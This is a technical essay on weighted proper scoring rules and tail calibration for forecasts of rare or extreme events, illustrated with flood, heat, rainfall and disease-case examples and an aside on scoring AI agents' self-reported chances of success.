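The Brier score penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, and the log score about five times as much. The overestimate is indeed the worse error when the precaution costs 5. The threshold is then 0.5%, so the user should not take the precaution. The overestimate leads the user to spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1, while the underestimate does no harm. But the underestimate is the worse error when the precaution costs 0.5, because the threshold is then 0.05% and the precaution is worth taking. The overestimate does no harm, while the underestimate leads the user to accept an expected loss of 1 to save 0.5.

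A wrong report misleads only users whose thresholds lie between the report and the true probability. For a user with threshold c, the expected cost of the wrong decision, as a share of the loss, is the distance between c and the true probability. The overestimate misleads users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, where that distance can reach 0.9 percentage points. The underestimate misleads users with thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1%, where the distance is at most 0.09 points. The log score gives these two ranges about the same total weight, although mistakes in the higher range cost more.

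An evaluator who mainly cares about cheap precautions against rare disasters may therefore need a score that puts much more weight on very low thresholds than the log score does, even though the log score heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts of events that then happen.

### The beta family

One way to move the weight is the beta family of scores, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005. Its weight function has two parameters:

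w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

With α = β = 1, all thresholds have the same weight, which gives half the Brier score. As both parameters approach zero, the weights approach those of the log score. The average threshold, weighted by w(c), is α/(α + β), and the weight is more concentrated when α and β are larger. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the family to score AI agents' estimates of their own chance of success, and notes that the family is strictly proper whenever both parameters are positive. This is because every interval of thresholds then has some weight.

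For the precaution costing 0.5, an evaluator could set α = 1 and β = 1,999, which puts the average threshold at 0.05%. The report of 0.01%, an underestimate, now has almost six times the regret of the report of 1%. The maximum penalties also have the same ratio as the costs of the two errors, 999.5 to 0.5. The penalty for forecasting 0% for an event that happens is β/α = 1,999 times the penalty for forecasting 100% for one that doesn't.

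When the main danger is an agent that is sure it will succeed and then fails, α should be larger than β. For example, an overseer who lets an agent continue only if its chance of success is above 90% has a threshold of 0.9, so the weight should be near 1, which requires the larger α. Raghu and colleagues suggest making α smaller than β in this case, but under their own formulas that penalizes the overconfident agent less. With α = 2 and β = 4, one of the scores they report, the maximum penalty is 1/60 for that agent and 1/30 for one that is sure it will fail and then succeeds. Working out the threshold before choosing the parameters prevents putting the weight at the wrong end.

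### Choosing the weights

An evaluator can set the weights by listing the decisions that depend on the forecast and finding the threshold for each. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) represents a single decision as a spike of weight at its threshold, and a set of decisions as a sum of spikes. If the size of each spike is the loss at stake, the total score is the money users lose compared with perfect foresight.

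Suppose the town has two decisions to make. The council's barriers cost $20,000 to put up and prevent $200,000 of damage, so the threshold is 10%. A care home can move its residents upstairs for $500 and prevent a loss of $50,000, so its threshold is 1%.

| Avoidable cost over ten years | Flat system | Warning system | Warning system with quiet-day forecasts below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | $720,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
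| Care home | $198,000 | $1,823,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $918,000 | $1,903,000 | $82,000 |

The warning system is much better for the council but ruinous for the care home, which would move its residents every day. If the town had listed only the barriers, it would have chosen the warning system without noticing the problem. In the last column, lowering the quiet-day forecasts makes the warning system far better than its rival for both users.

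This method assumes that users can decide each case separately. If a company's reviewers can read only 50 answers a day, they need to know which 50 carry the most risk. Flores and colleagues recommend measures of ranking for such situations.

The evaluator should also keep some weight on all the other thresholds. If all the weight is at 1% and 10%, every forecast between them gets the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish a 2% risk from a 9% one. Adding a small multiple of the Brier or log score makes the total strictly proper. It also gives some protection if the list is incomplete or someone later finds a cheaper precaution. There is no formula for how large this share should be, but the evaluator can vary it and see whether the ranking changes.

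The evaluator should publish the weights before seeing the results, so that forecasters can work hardest on the probabilities that matter most. This also stops the evaluator from choosing the winner afterwards by adjusting the weights. With the two flood systems, for example, the evaluator could change the winner just by moving weight from thresholds around 2% to thresholds around 10%.

### Limiting the score to a plausible range

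Often nobody knows the exact costs, but experts can rule out some thresholds. Flores and colleagues argue that the score should then average the elementary loss only over the plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. They were responding to Assel and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would consider.

Flores and colleagues repeated that team's simulation, in which 20% of patients have a disease and the relevant thresholds run from 5% to 20%. A highly sensitive test, which misses few cases, had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.20 for declaring everyone healthy. Over the relevant thresholds alone, the test did better, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.35 for declaring everyone healthy.

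The calculation is simple. Let clip(x) raise any number below a to a and lower any number above b to b. The average elementary loss over the range is then

[(y − clip(p))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

Flores and colleagues also tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors use these predictions to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared three ordinary models with one trained to focus on a threshold of 2%. The focused model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the recommended range of thresholds, however, its score was about 18% better than theirs.

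For tamoxifen, the focused model is the better choice, and Flores and colleagues found that moderate changes to the range didn't alter this. But the model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds. A treatment with worse side effects would need a higher threshold, so a hospital that reused the model's probabilities to decide on such a treatment could end up with the worst of the four models.

A score with a limited range is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports below the range get the same score, as do all reports above it. Suppose an evaluator chooses a range of 0.5% to 5%, and the true probability is again 0.1%. The report of 0.01% now has no regret, and neither does a report of zero, because clipping turns both reports and the true probability into 0.5%. If the town then finds the precaution that costs 0.5, it will need to know whether the probability is above that precaution's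 threshold of 0.05%, but the score will have given forecasters no reason to get this right.

A wide range reduces this risk, but spreading the weight evenly over it favours the higher thresholds. Between 0.01% and 1%, an even spread puts 91% of the weight above 0.1%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar problem, uncertainty about how common a disease is, by spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. Over the same range, this puts about half the weight on each side of 0.1%. It suits rare disasters better, because estimates of their costs can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

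The main alternative is a beta weight centred on the most likely threshold. In *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), Zhu, Zheng and Chan propose lopsided beta weights for medical models. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds but have no good way to choose how concentrated a beta distribution should be. This seems right, but a beta weight has the advantage of never falling to zero between 0 and 1. Putting most of the weight on a range and a little everywhere else keeps the simplicity of the range without letting forecasters ignore thresholds outside it.

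### The infinite penalty at zero

Under the log score's threshold weights, each tenfold reduction in a forecast adds about 2.3 to the penalty if the event happens, because users with thresholds in another tenfold range wrongly decide not to take precautions. Users who rely on a forecast of zero take no precaution, however cheap, so the penalty for a wrong forecast of zero covers infinitely many of these ranges and is infinite.

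Betting helps explain the log score's penalty. Tammet and colleagues describe a gambler who divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the forecast. At even odds, the average log score determines how fast the gambler's wealth grows. A gambler who puts everything on "no" loses it all if the answer is yes, and can't win it back later. The log score therefore suits losses that can't be recovered.

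The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that using the log score means treating "wrongly describing something extremely improbable as having zero probability" as unforgivable, a value judgment he considered unacceptable. The penalty for this error is infinite, so it can decide a ranking. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' solar flare data, the Korean agency ranks below Trinity College Dublin on the log score because its average is infinite, against Trinity's 0.587. On the Brier score the Korean agency is ahead, by 0.184 to 0.193. A forecast of zero may also be just a small probability that was rounded down. Raghu and colleagues note that the confidence AI agents state in words often clusters near 95% or 100%. An agent that states 100% and then fails gets an infinite penalty.

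Most evaluators compromise by setting a floor. Tammet and colleagues and Raghu and colleagues both raise any forecast below one in a million to that figure, which limits the penalty to 13.8. Metaculus's minimum of 0.1% limits it to 6.9. In terms of thresholds, a floor removes all the weight below it, so it is another limited range and has the same weakness. (Clipping also has side effects in training, which a later section covers.)

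The floor should therefore be below the threshold of the cheapest precaution anyone might take. A safeguard that costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $10 billion is worth having if the chance of disaster is above one in ten million. With a floor of one in a million, a forecast of one in two million gets the same score as a forecast of zero, even though only the first justifies the safeguard.

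## Scoring forecasts of how large an event will be, and checking their tails

A yes/no score treats a river that tops the town's three-metre wall by ten centimetres the same as one that tops it by two metres. That may be enough for deciding whether to put up barriers, but not for deciding how high to build the wall or how much insurance to buy. Those decisions need a forecast of the river's peak, and a score that covers the whole forecast distribution but still emphasizes high water. The thresholds below are sizes, such as three metres, rather than probabilities at which someone acts.

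### Why the size of the event matters

Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that next year's flood losses will exceed $1 million. Both expect a power-law tail, but the first puts the tail index α at 3 and the second at 1.16. Under a power law, losses above a level K average K × α/(α − 1), which is $1.5 million for the first forecaster and $7.25 million for the second. The expected annual cost of such losses is therefore $15,000 under the first forecast and $72,500 under the second. Both forecasters would still get the same score if they were scored only on whether losses exceed $1 million.

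Nassim Taleb argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that researchers often confuse the probability of an event with the exposure to it. This does little harm when tails are thin. For a normal distribution, multiplying a one-in-a-thousand level by the probability of passing it underestimates the expected loss from events past that level by only about 8%. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, which matches the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the land, the same calculation gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than seven, however high the level.

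Probability and exposure can move in opposite directions. In one of Taleb's examples, losses follow a lognormal distribution with a fixed mean of 1. When the spread parameter σ doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 31% to 16%, but the contribution of such losses to the expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.84. Taleb also describes Morgan Stanley's 2007 hedge against a property "collapse", which would gain from a mild fall in prices but lose heavily from a large one. The bank could therefore predict a fall correctly and still lose money.

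Taleb concludes that calibration on yes/no questions is weak evidence of performance outside simple bets. In 2022 he and several co-authors used this argument to criticise superforecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's programme for finding and training good geopolitical forecasters, and called it a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the programme never tried to estimate tails. US intelligence agencies sponsored it to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the question writers chose events they thought 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

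The reply also points out that precaution depends on probabilities. Without some judgment of which threats are too implausible to act on, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether their methods help with tail risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They also agree that estimating the tail of, say, war deaths requires forecasts of whole distributions and scores to match. Taleb is right about any single yes/no question, but a series of them can do much better. For a loss Y that can't be negative,

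expected loss = ∫ P(Y > z) dz, for z from 0 upwards

so a forecaster who gives the right probability of passing every level also gives the right expected loss. Taleb notes that copying an open-ended payoff with yes/no bets would take infinitely many of them. The CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold, scores just such a series.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The ordinary CRPS gives every threshold the same weight. Gneiting and Ranjan, who showed that weighting by the outcome makes a proper score improper, recommended putting the weight inside the integral instead:

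twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

As with the weighted sums for yes/no forecasts, the score is proper if the evaluator fixes w(z) in advance. The simplest weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI weather models with a physics-based one, illustrates the score with a forecast of extreme heat. The local record is 40 °C, and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, which gives an 84% chance of a new record. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score adds up F(z)² from 40 to 43 °C and (1 − F(z))² above 43 °C, giving 1.45. If it stays below 40 °C, the score adds up (1 − F(z))² above 40 °C, giving 0.60. The score therefore penalises a false alarm, but less than a forecast that is two degrees too low.

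The table adds two rival forecasts with the same standard deviation. The last column shows each forecaster's expected score if the forecast centred on 41 °C is correct.

| Mean of forecast | Chance of a record | Score if no record | Score if 41 °C | Score if 43 °C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 16% | 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.84 | 0.97 |
| 41 °C | 84% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 43 °C | 99.9% | 2.44 | 1.45 | 0.23 | 1.45 |

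The forecaster who says 43 °C wins when 43 °C arrives, but loses far more on the other days.

The evaluator can get the same score by raising every value below 40 °C to 40 °C, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. This is convenient for weather models that issue an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 simulated futures, instead of a formula. After this adjustment, the evaluator takes the average distance between the simulated temperatures and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of simulated temperatures.

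The clipped score ignores differences below the record. A day that reaches 39.9 °C gets the same score as one that reaches 25 °C, and the score doesn't depend on how the forecast spreads the 16% of its probability that lies below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore report the ordinary CRPS as well. An evaluator can instead give every threshold some weight, with more on those above the record. Raising the clipping threshold removes part of the integral, which can lower the score but never raise it, however bad the forecast, so scores are comparable only at the same threshold.

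The weights can also represent damage. Suppose a flood does no damage until the river reaches three metres, then $2 million per metre up to four metres, and $20 million per metre above that. If w(z) takes the values 0, 2 and 20 over those ranges, the result is the CRPS for the damage, in millions of dollars. This answers much of Taleb's objection, because the score measures how well the exposure was forecast. It works only if damage depends on the river's height alone and the evaluator knows roughly how damage rises with height.

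### Likelihood scores for the tail

The log score has tail versions too. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two in 2011. For a threshold t and a forecast with density f, they are:

- Conditional likelihood score: −log[f(y) / (1 − F(t))] if y > t, and 0 otherwise
- Censored likelihood score: −log f(y) if y > t, and −log F(t) otherwise

The conditional score divides the forecast density by the forecast probability of passing the threshold, so it scores only the forecast of how large the event will be if it happens. It is proper, unlike an ordinary log score counted only on flood days, but it doesn't reward forecasters for getting the chance of the event right.

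The censored score merges everything below the threshold into a single outcome, "no record". It depends on both the chance of a record and the forecast of its size. The next table compares the 41 °C forecast with a complacent version that has the same shape above 40 °C but puts only 8.4% probability there, a tenth as much.

| Score | 41 °C forecast, 43 °C occurs | 41 °C forecast, no record | Complacent, 43 °C occurs | Complacent, no record |
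|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.45 | 0.60 | 2.79 | 0.01 |
| Conditional likelihood | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Censored likelihood | 2.92 | 1.84 | 5.22 | 0.09 |

The two forecasts get the same conditional score, even though one of them gives the record almost no chance. The conditional score is useful for comparing forecasts of severity, but an evaluator should never use it alone. The censored score, like the threshold-weighted CRPS, leaves out only the forecast's shape below the threshold.

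The main difference between those two is how they treat near misses. The censored score looks at the density at the exact outcome, so a forecast concentrated tightly around 42.9 °C, with no density at 43 °C, gets an infinite penalty if 43 °C occurs. The threshold-weighted CRPS would penalize it hardly at all. The censored score also needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't directly supply. On the other hand, it punishes a forecaster who gave almost no chance to what happened, as the log score does. (Whether either score makes it easier to detect the better forecaster depends on the number of cases, which the next section covers.)

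### When the forecast is a single number

Many forecasts give only a single number, such as the expected rainfall. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring these forecasts without creating the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart (2021) found a way for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*.

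Choosing cases by their forecasts lets forecasters manipulate the evaluation, as does any weight that depends on a forecaster's own report. In Taggart's example, an agency has an automated rainfall system, A, and a more expensive system, B, whose maintainers see A's forecast before issuing their own. The agency wants to know whether B is better in heavy rain. If it assesses only hours in which at least one forecast is 20 mm or more, B's maintainers can add an hour to the test by forecasting 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than A's forecast. If it selects hours by A's forecasts alone, A's developers can avoid the comparison by forecasting just under 20 mm.

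Taggart's alternative keeps every hour and splits the squared error into two parts, one for low values and one for high. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold a, the part for high values is

S(x, y) = (y − a)² 1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)² 1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a) 1{x ≥ a}

This score is consistent for the mean, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting the mean of what they believe.

This score penalizes false alarms more than misses. With a threshold of 20 mm, a forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain gets a penalty of (25 − 20)², or 25. A forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm gets −25 − 2(−10)(5), or 75. The ordinary squared error is 100 in both cases. If the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold, each a distance d from it, the penalty is 3d² for a false alarm and d² for a miss.

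To see why, suppose each user acts when the forecast exceeds a certain level, and regrets a wrong decision in proportion to how far the outcome was from that level. The score adds up the regret of all users whose levels are above 20 mm. In both the miss and the false alarm, the users who decide wrongly are those with levels between 20 and 25 mm. The rain was at most 5 mm above their levels in the miss, but 5 to 10 mm below them in the false alarm.

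The heavier penalty for false alarms doesn't make forecasters too cautious, because they still get the best expected score by reporting their mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks 15 mm and 35 mm are equally likely, so the mean is 25 mm. Reporting 25 mm has an expected score of 87.5, while reporting either 20 mm or 30 mm has an expected score of 112.5. If an evaluator who thinks misses are worse than false alarms multiplied the penalty for misses, that would bring back the reward for exaggeration. Asking for a high quantile, such as the level that rain has a 10% chance of exceeding, is a safer way to get a cautious figure, and Taggart gives similar scores for quantiles.

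The split can reveal differences that the total score hides. In Taggart's simulated data, two systems have nearly the same mean squared error, but one is significantly better above a threshold of 10 and the other below it. The score for high values doesn't depend on how far a forecast falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 20 mm and 25 mm of rain falls, forecasts of 5 mm and 19 mm both receive a penalty of 25. The evaluator also needs the full forecast distribution to distinguish a forecaster who is nearly sure of 10 mm from one who expects a dry day with a small chance of a deluge, because no score for the mean can separate them if their means are the same.

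### Choosing the units

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so an average over many places depends mostly on the places with the largest numbers. Suppose a model forecasts 80,000 cases of a disease in a capital city that turns out to have 100,000, and 250 in a rural district that turns out to have 500. For single-number forecasts the CRPS is the absolute error, which is 20,000 in the capital and 250 in the district. The capital counts 80 times as much, even though the forecast for the district was proportionally much worse. Taking natural logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes first changes the errors to 0.22 and 0.69, so the district counts about three times as much.

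The CRPS remains proper if the evaluator takes logarithms of both the forecast distribution and the outcome. Counts can be zero, so in practice the evaluator first adds a small number. Taking logarithms is equivalent to using a threshold weight of w(z) = 1/z. The range from 100 to 200 cases then has the same total weight as the range from 100,000 to 200,000, whereas the raw score gives the higher range 1,000 times as much. Logarithms therefore reduce the influence of large places, but also the emphasis on large outbreaks in any one place, which the evaluator may have wanted to increase.

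Scoring on a log scale can also change which single-number forecast is best. If 100 and 10,000 cases are equally likely, a forecast of 5,050, the mean, has the best expected score under squared error. Under squared error on the log scale, the best forecast is 1,000, which is too low for ordering enough vaccine to cover the expected total.

Raw units are the right choice when harm adds up across places. If each case does about the same harm wherever it occurs, an error of 20,000 cases matters more than an error of 250. The argument for relative units is strongest when the evaluator wants to know which model works best in general, because a raw average may reflect little more than one city. Relative units also suit places that have adapted to their own conditions. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2024) gives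 the example of drains in a wet region, which can handle storms that would flood a dry one. Accuracy therefore matters equally in both regions, though the amounts of rain differ greatly. Logarithms also help when tails are very heavy, because if losses have no finite mean, the expected CRPS in dollars is infinite and the average score does not converge.

A fixed local yardstick is often enough. Van Velthoven and colleagues set their thresholds at the local record plus a multiple of the year-to-year variation in the local monthly extreme. A heatwave that beats the record by 2 °C is then further into the tail where that variation is small than where it is large. The yardstick comes from past data, so a forecaster can't influence it.

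Dividing each score by the forecast's own spread is riskier, because a forecaster can then improve the score by exaggerating the uncertainty. The scaled CRPS, which Ólafsdóttir and colleagues build on, adds a term to prevent this. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, the score, with lower values better, is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

Suppose the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who reports a standard deviation of 10 lowers the expected value of the first term from 1.00 to 0.71. But the second term grows by more, and the expected total rises from 1.06 to 1.92, so the honest report again gets the better expected score. Like the log score, this score is locally scale invariant, which means that a small error of a given size relative to the local spread worsens the expected score by the same amount everywhere. Under the ordinary CRPS,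 the same proportional error worsens the expected score ten times as much where the spread is ten times as large.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues apply the same scaling to the threshold-weighted CRPS, so that errors in predicting the size of extremes count equally across places. Their score needs care with very rare events. If an exceedance happens after a forecast gave it a tiny probability p, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, much faster than under the log score, so a single surprise can decide the comparison.

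### Checking the tail's calibration

A score ranks forecasters but doesn't show what is wrong with their forecasts, so even the top-ranked forecaster's tails may be too thin. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a direct check of whether forecasts of extremes match what happens. It separately tests the forecasts of how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold and of how far it goes beyond it.

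Suppose a system has issued 1,000 daily forecasts of the river's peak, and the threshold t is the top of the three-metre wall.

1. Add up the forecast probabilities of passing the threshold, 1 − F(t), over all 1,000 days. Say they come to 8.
2. Count the days on which the river passed it, say 10. The occurrence ratio is 10/8, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave floods too little probability.
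3. For each of the 10 floods, work out how much of the forecast's tail lay below the actual peak: v = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). A value of 0.9 means that, according to the forecast, 90% of floods over the wall would have been smaller than this one.
4. Check whether these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the forecasts of severity are right. Too many values near 1 mean that the tail is too light.
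5. Repeat the check at higher thresholds, as far as the data allow.

In the example, suppose the forecast for the height above the wall, given a flood, is always exponential with a mean of 0.5 metres. The actual heights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 metres. For the flood of 0.5 metres, v = 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63, and for the flood of 2.5 metres it is 0.99.

| Level u | Share of floods that should have v ≤ u | Actual share | Combined ratio (should equal u) |
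|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |

Three floods were in the top tenth of the forecast range, where we would expect one, so the system seems to underestimate severity as well as frequency. The last column is Allen and colleagues' combined measure, the number of floods with v at or below u divided by the 8 floods that the system forecast. At u = 0.9 it looks nearly perfect, but only because two errors offset each other: there were too many floods, and too few of them were moderate. It therefore helps to look at the two parts separately. The evidence from ten floods is weak, since a perfectly calibrated system would have three or more in the top tenth about 7% of the time.

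Neither part is sufficient alone. A system could describe the severity of floods perfectly while giving them a tenth of their true probability. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose exceedance probabilities are right on average but who assigns the wide, high-risk distributions to the wrong days. The occurrence ratio is exactly 1, yet that day's forecast always gives the largest events almost no chance of happening.

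In their test on European rainfall, an evaluator who relied on the average CRPS without this check would have picked the model with the wrong tail. The test used about 81,500 one-day-ahead forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared two ways of statistically correcting the European weather centre's ensemble. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier one. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, and it looked much better calibrated overall than the raw ensemble. But it badly underestimated heavy rain, while the other version was close to calibrated at 5, 10 and 15 mm.

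Even the better model was not flawless. A statistical test rejected its forecasts of severity at 5 mm, and another gave some evidence against its forecast frequency at 15 mm. These tests assume independent cases, though, and neighbouring stations often get the same storm, so they probably overstate the evidence against it. The problem isn't confined to simple formulas. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, including generative neural networks, all failed the check. (A later section describes their attempts to train the fault away.)

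As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster can pass a tail calibration check by issuing the same long-run distribution every day. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by information available when the forecast was made, such as the season or the day's weather pattern, and repeating the check within each group. The constant forecast then fails because it gives too little probability to floods in the wet group and too much in the dry one. But each group contains fewer extremes, so the evaluator soon has too few for the check. A tail-weighted score measures discrimination without this grouping, which is a good reason to use both the score and the check.

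### What no score can identify

An evaluator may want to know about the tail itself, such as whether losses follow a power law and with what index. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper score can reliably determine this, however the evaluator weights it.

Their argument uses a mixture. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, and consider the forecast F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G, which adds a small share λ of F. Far enough out, the heavier tail always dominates, so F_λ has the tail index of F however small λ is. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecast P when the truth is Q. For any proper score,

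S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, so a forecast with the wrong tail index can have an expected score arbitrarily close to perfect.

Suppose flood losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. A rival forecast gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to a power law that starts at $1 million and has α = 2.

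| Loss exceeds | True chance | Chance under the rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.674% | 0.677% |
| $10 million | 0.0045% | 0.0055% |
| $20 million | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 400,000 |

The rival mixture makes a loss above $20 million about 1,200 times as likely, yet its expected CRPS is only 27 cents higher than the true distribution's $500,000. The gap is the same for the more dangerous mistake of reporting the exponential distribution when the mixture is the truth. Counting only thresholds above $10 million doesn't help, because the gap then falls to a few hundredths of a cent. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together doesn't help either. Asking forecasters for the tail index directly also doesn't work. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true index the uniquely best answer.

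The result matters when people choose AI models by their average score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which scores the distributions predicted by general-purpose models for tables of data, warns that forecasts with similar expected scores can have different tails.

Tail-weighted scores still have uses. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people mostly use the tail index to estimate something else, such as a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and that these are easier to score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues write that scoring a forecast of the year's highest water level is no different in principle from scoring any other forecast. In the table, the two forecasts give almost the same answer for any loss up to $5 million, so a town that cares only about those losses can use either.

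Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, make progress on the tail index by changing what is scored. They take the k largest losses and divide each by the (k+1)th largest. If the tail is a power law, these ratios approach a simple distribution that depends only on the tail index α, and an ordinary proper score can compare forecasts of that distribution. As the sample grows, the (k+1)th largest loss rises, so the method uses losses further into the tail and eventually favours the right index. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method scores forecasts of the ratios rather than the original forecasts. Two forecasters who agree on α but disagree tenfold about the chance of a large loss would tie. The method also assumes a power-law tail and needs enough large losses for the pattern to show.

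Tail calibration has a similar limit. It is defined for ever higher thresholds, but the evaluator can check only those that enough outcomes have exceeded. If the largest loss in the town's records is $8 million, neither a score nor a calibration check provides much evidence about the chance of a $20 million loss. The evaluator then has to judge the forecaster's reasons for the assumed shape of the tail, such as how much water the valley can hold, what stands in the flood's path and what floods have cost in similar towns.

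## How many rare cases a comparison needs

The town has ten years of forecasts but only four floods. Even with the right score, it needs to know whether four floods are enough to show which system is better. For yes/no forecasts, the log score gives a quick estimate of how many cases a comparison needs.

### Counting evidence in nats

Suppose floods happen on 0.1% of days, independently of each other. One forecaster always gives a 0.1% chance of a flood, another always gives 0.01%, and the council starts with even odds on which is right. A flood multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by ten, because that forecaster gave it ten times the probability. A day without a flood multiplies them by 0.999/0.9999, lowering them by about 0.09%.

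Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, and each day's logarithm is the gap between the two log scores. With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat, and a gap of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The first forecaster's average gain per day is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which takes about 2,100 days on average. Against a rival who always gives 1%, the gain is 0.0067 nats a day, so reaching the same odds takes about 450 days.

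These are averages, and the actual result depends heavily on luck. The table shows what 2,100 days could bring in the first comparison.

| Floods in 2,100 days | Chance of this | Odds for the correct forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.15 to 1 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 19% | 150 to 1 |
| 4 or more | 16% | At least 1,500 to 1 |

The council has only a 35% chance of reaching 20 to 1, and a 12% chance of seeing no floods and favouring the wrong forecaster. With 4,300 days, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to about 80%.

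The comparison with the 1% forecaster is quicker because dry days count as evidence against that forecaster, who expects 4.5 floods in 450 days. The actual chance of no floods in that time is 64%, and that result would put the odds at 59 to 1 in favor of the correct forecaster. We can therefore detect overstated risk fairly soon, but we have to wait for floods to detect understated risk.

If floods and both forecasts in the first comparison were ten times rarer, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 21,000 days, but the expected number of floods would still be about two. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a similar result for forecasts of ranges and extreme quantiles. As events become rarer, the number of cases needed grows in proportion, but the number of events needed stays the same. In one simulation, Coelho compared an exact range with one somewhat too narrow or too wide.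 A cautious test that makes no assumptions about the outcomes took a median of 126 to 237 misses to tell them apart, whether the ranges were meant to contain 80% of outcomes or 99.5%.

Coelho's proof also implies that any test needs at least about 2,400 days to keep the risk of choosing wrongly between the 0.1% and 0.01% forecasters below 5% in both directions.

Comparing forecasters takes fewer cases when they can tell dangerous days from safe ones. A system that forecasts a 50% chance of a flood scores 6.2 nats more than one that forecasts 0.1% if the flood happens, and only 0.7 nats less if it doesn't. The estimates above are for forecasters who never change their forecast, who are the hardest to compare.

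### When a few cases hold most of the total

Counting events works for yes/no forecasts that all have the same stakes. If the evaluator scores errors in dollars, or weights cases by the money at risk, a few cases can dominate the average. Under a Pareto distribution, a power law with tail index α, the top fraction p of cases holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. With α = 1.2, the top 1% of cases hold about 46% of the total and the top 0.01% hold 22%. A test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none of that top 0.01%, so it will usually underestimate the total.

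When the variance is finite, halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many cases. With α = 1.2, the variance is infinite and the typical error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

Scoring by squared error can make this worse. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) point out in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that squaring errors halves their tail index. Errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance.

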